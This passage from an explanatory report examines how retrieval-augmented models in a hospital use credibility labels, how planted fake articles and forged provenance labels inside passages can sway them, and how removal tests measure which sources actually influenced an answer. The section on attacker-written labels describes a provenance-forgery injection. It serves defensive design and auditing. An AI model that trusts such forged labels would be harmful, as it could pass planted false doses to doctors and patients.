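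credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / t⌋, 1), S)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. A highly relevant article starts at 3 and drops to 2 once it passes the age limit. If an article's source has a reliability of 1, the final label is low, no matter how relevant or recent it is.

The models were trained on about 15,000 examples with labels based on relevance, along with GPT-3.5's explanations of how the labelled documents led to the right answer. One test had questions about recent news and supplied three fake articles for every real one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

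| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1 | 40.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, trained to use labels | Not tested | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use labels | Not tested | 61.3 |

Labels helped most of the untrained models but made the largest one much worse. The trained models did best, although none of the labels in their training were based on a source's reliability. Some of this gain came from practice at answering questions. A version of LLaMA-2 7B trained on similar questions without labels scored 38.3% when it received labels in this test, about six points below the version trained to use them. The gap was much larger on questions where some documents were out of date, at 58.9% against 82.6%.

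All of these models are now old, and the news test gave them perfectly accurate reliability ratings, low for every fake article and high for every real one. A hospital's labels would contain mistakes. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a test that separates how well a model uses credibility scores from how accurate the scores are. In one version, genuine Wikipedia documents always get a score of 10 and planted ones a score of 1, which gives an upper limit on performance. In the other, a language model assigns the scores itself.

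Pan and colleagues recommend keeping documents with low ratings in the context, because removing them might discard useful information if a rating is wrong. That makes sense for a document that is merely old or only partly relevant. If the hospital has revoked a source, removing its text would be safer, since no instruction or training described here eliminates the text's influence.

### Labels that an attacker can write

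A model reads labels and passages in the same stream of tokens, so an attacker who controls a passage could include a false label attributing the text to the ministry. The model would then receive both this label and the one from the hospital's software. A convincing imitation could well work, given how little the tags mattered in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

None of these experiments on source preference directly tested a forged label inside a passage. Song and colleagues came closest when they put the names of favoured sources on items from elsewhere, which made agents choose those items more often. Training a model to rely on labels could make a successful forgery more damaging, because the model would give the false label more weight.

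The hospital's software can reduce the risk by writing labels only from verified provenance records and removing anything in a passage that imitates the labels' format. It can't remove every claim a text makes about its own origin, because genuine guidelines make such claims too. For decisions that must not depend on how the model reads a label, the operator needs enforcement outside the model, as with the trust labels that block payments. A label in the prompt is still useful for less serious decisions, such as which of two permitted guidelines to give more weight, though its effect may be partial, as it was with the list of trusted domains in the Icelandic prompt.

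### Sources retrieved, cited and influential

After an answer is given, the hospital may want to know which sources the model took into account. Retrieved sources are those the system placed in the context, cited sources are those the answer names, and influential sources are those whose removal would have changed the answer. A system might retrieve ten passages and cite two, even though a passage it didn't cite determined the dose.

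To measure influence, researchers remove one passage, run the model again on the same question, and compare the outputs. The most precise comparison uses the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. If p is a word's probability with the passage and p′ its probability without it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ p ln(p / p′)

where the sum covers all possible words. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 80% and "no" 20% with the passage, and 60% and 40% without it. Then

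D = 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.092

The passage had some influence, but a model that always picks the most likely word would write "yes" both times, so comparing only the written answers would miss that influence.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that has to compare written answers because the software running its model doesn't report probabilities. It calculates the change in the answer's words, Δa, and the change in its citations, Δc. Each is 1 minus the number of items the two versions share, divided by the number of different items in both together. The influence score is

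φ = 0.8 Δa + 0.2 Δc

Suppose an answer has ten distinct words, and removing a passage replaces two of them. The two versions share eight of twelve words, so Δa is about 0.33. If the original cited passages 1 and 2 and the new version cites 1 and 3, they share one of three citations, so Δc is about 0.67. The score is then 0.40.

This score doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. If removing a passage changed only "400" to "40" in a ten-word answer about a dose, the score would be about 0.15, lower than if two words had been replaced with synonyms. An auditor would need to read both answers as well as the score.

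### One cited source and seven uncited ones

ProvenAI compares each passage's score with the median for that question and combines the result with whether the answer cited the passage.

| | Score at or above the median | Score below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In the main example, the question was whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model, a small version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. By ProvenAI's scoring, one cited document was influential and the other only weakly influential, while seven of the eight uncited documents shifted the output.

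The example is weak evidence of a serious gap between citations and influence. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all of the wording or citations. If ten scores average 0.97 and none can exceed 1, the lowest must be at least about 0.7, so removing even the cited document with "weak" influence changed most of the output. The small model may have been unstable, rewriting its answer whenever the context changed. Replacing a document with an unrelated one of the same length would help show how much of the change was due to the document's content.

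This result also comes from only one question. Faizan and Alharthi ran the rest of ProvenAI on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test, because it needs 11 runs per question instead of one. In the full run, the model answered 53.5% of questions correctly and had an average citation score of 71.6%. These figures show that good citations and correct answers don't always go together, but they don't measure how much the sources influenced the answers. The citation score also checks only document titles, not whether a particular passage supports the answer.

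Removing one passage at a time can also underestimate influence. Suppose two planted passages contain the same false dose. If the auditor removes only one, the answer may stay the same because the other still supports it. Both passages would then appear to have no influence, even though removing them together would correct the answer.

Testing every combination soon requires a lot of computation, since ten passages have 1,024 subsets. Liao and colleagues could do it because each of their tasks had only eight pieces of evidence, or 256 subsets. According to Faizan and Alharthi, a method called ContextCite removes random combinations and uses the results to estimate how much each part of the context contributed. An operator with provenance records can more simply remove everything from one supplier at once. This would catch falsehoods repeated by a single website, but not those repeated across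 several sites that appear unrelated.

### What an auditor can conclude from citations

An auditor who sees only the answer and its citations can check whether the cited pages exist and support the claims, but cannot tell where an error came from. If a doctor gets an answer with the wrong dose and a link to a sound guideline, the error could have come from another retrieved passage or from the model's training.

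When a mistake could cause serious harm, she can use the retrieval log to rerun the model without a suspicious source. She should first run it several times with nothing removed, to see how much the answer varies between runs. A full removal test on a monthly sample of 200 answers, with ten passages each, would take 2,200 runs plus those repeats, which is probably affordable. She also needs the same version of the model, because a newer one might respond differently to the same passages.

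The distinction matters most when the hospital revokes a source. Searching the logs for answers that cited the source would miss any that it influenced without a citation. The staff should start with every answer for which the system retrieved a passage from that source, then use removal tests to decide which doctors to contact first. An answer with a low score may still be unsafe, so an expert has to check the remaining answers about doses.
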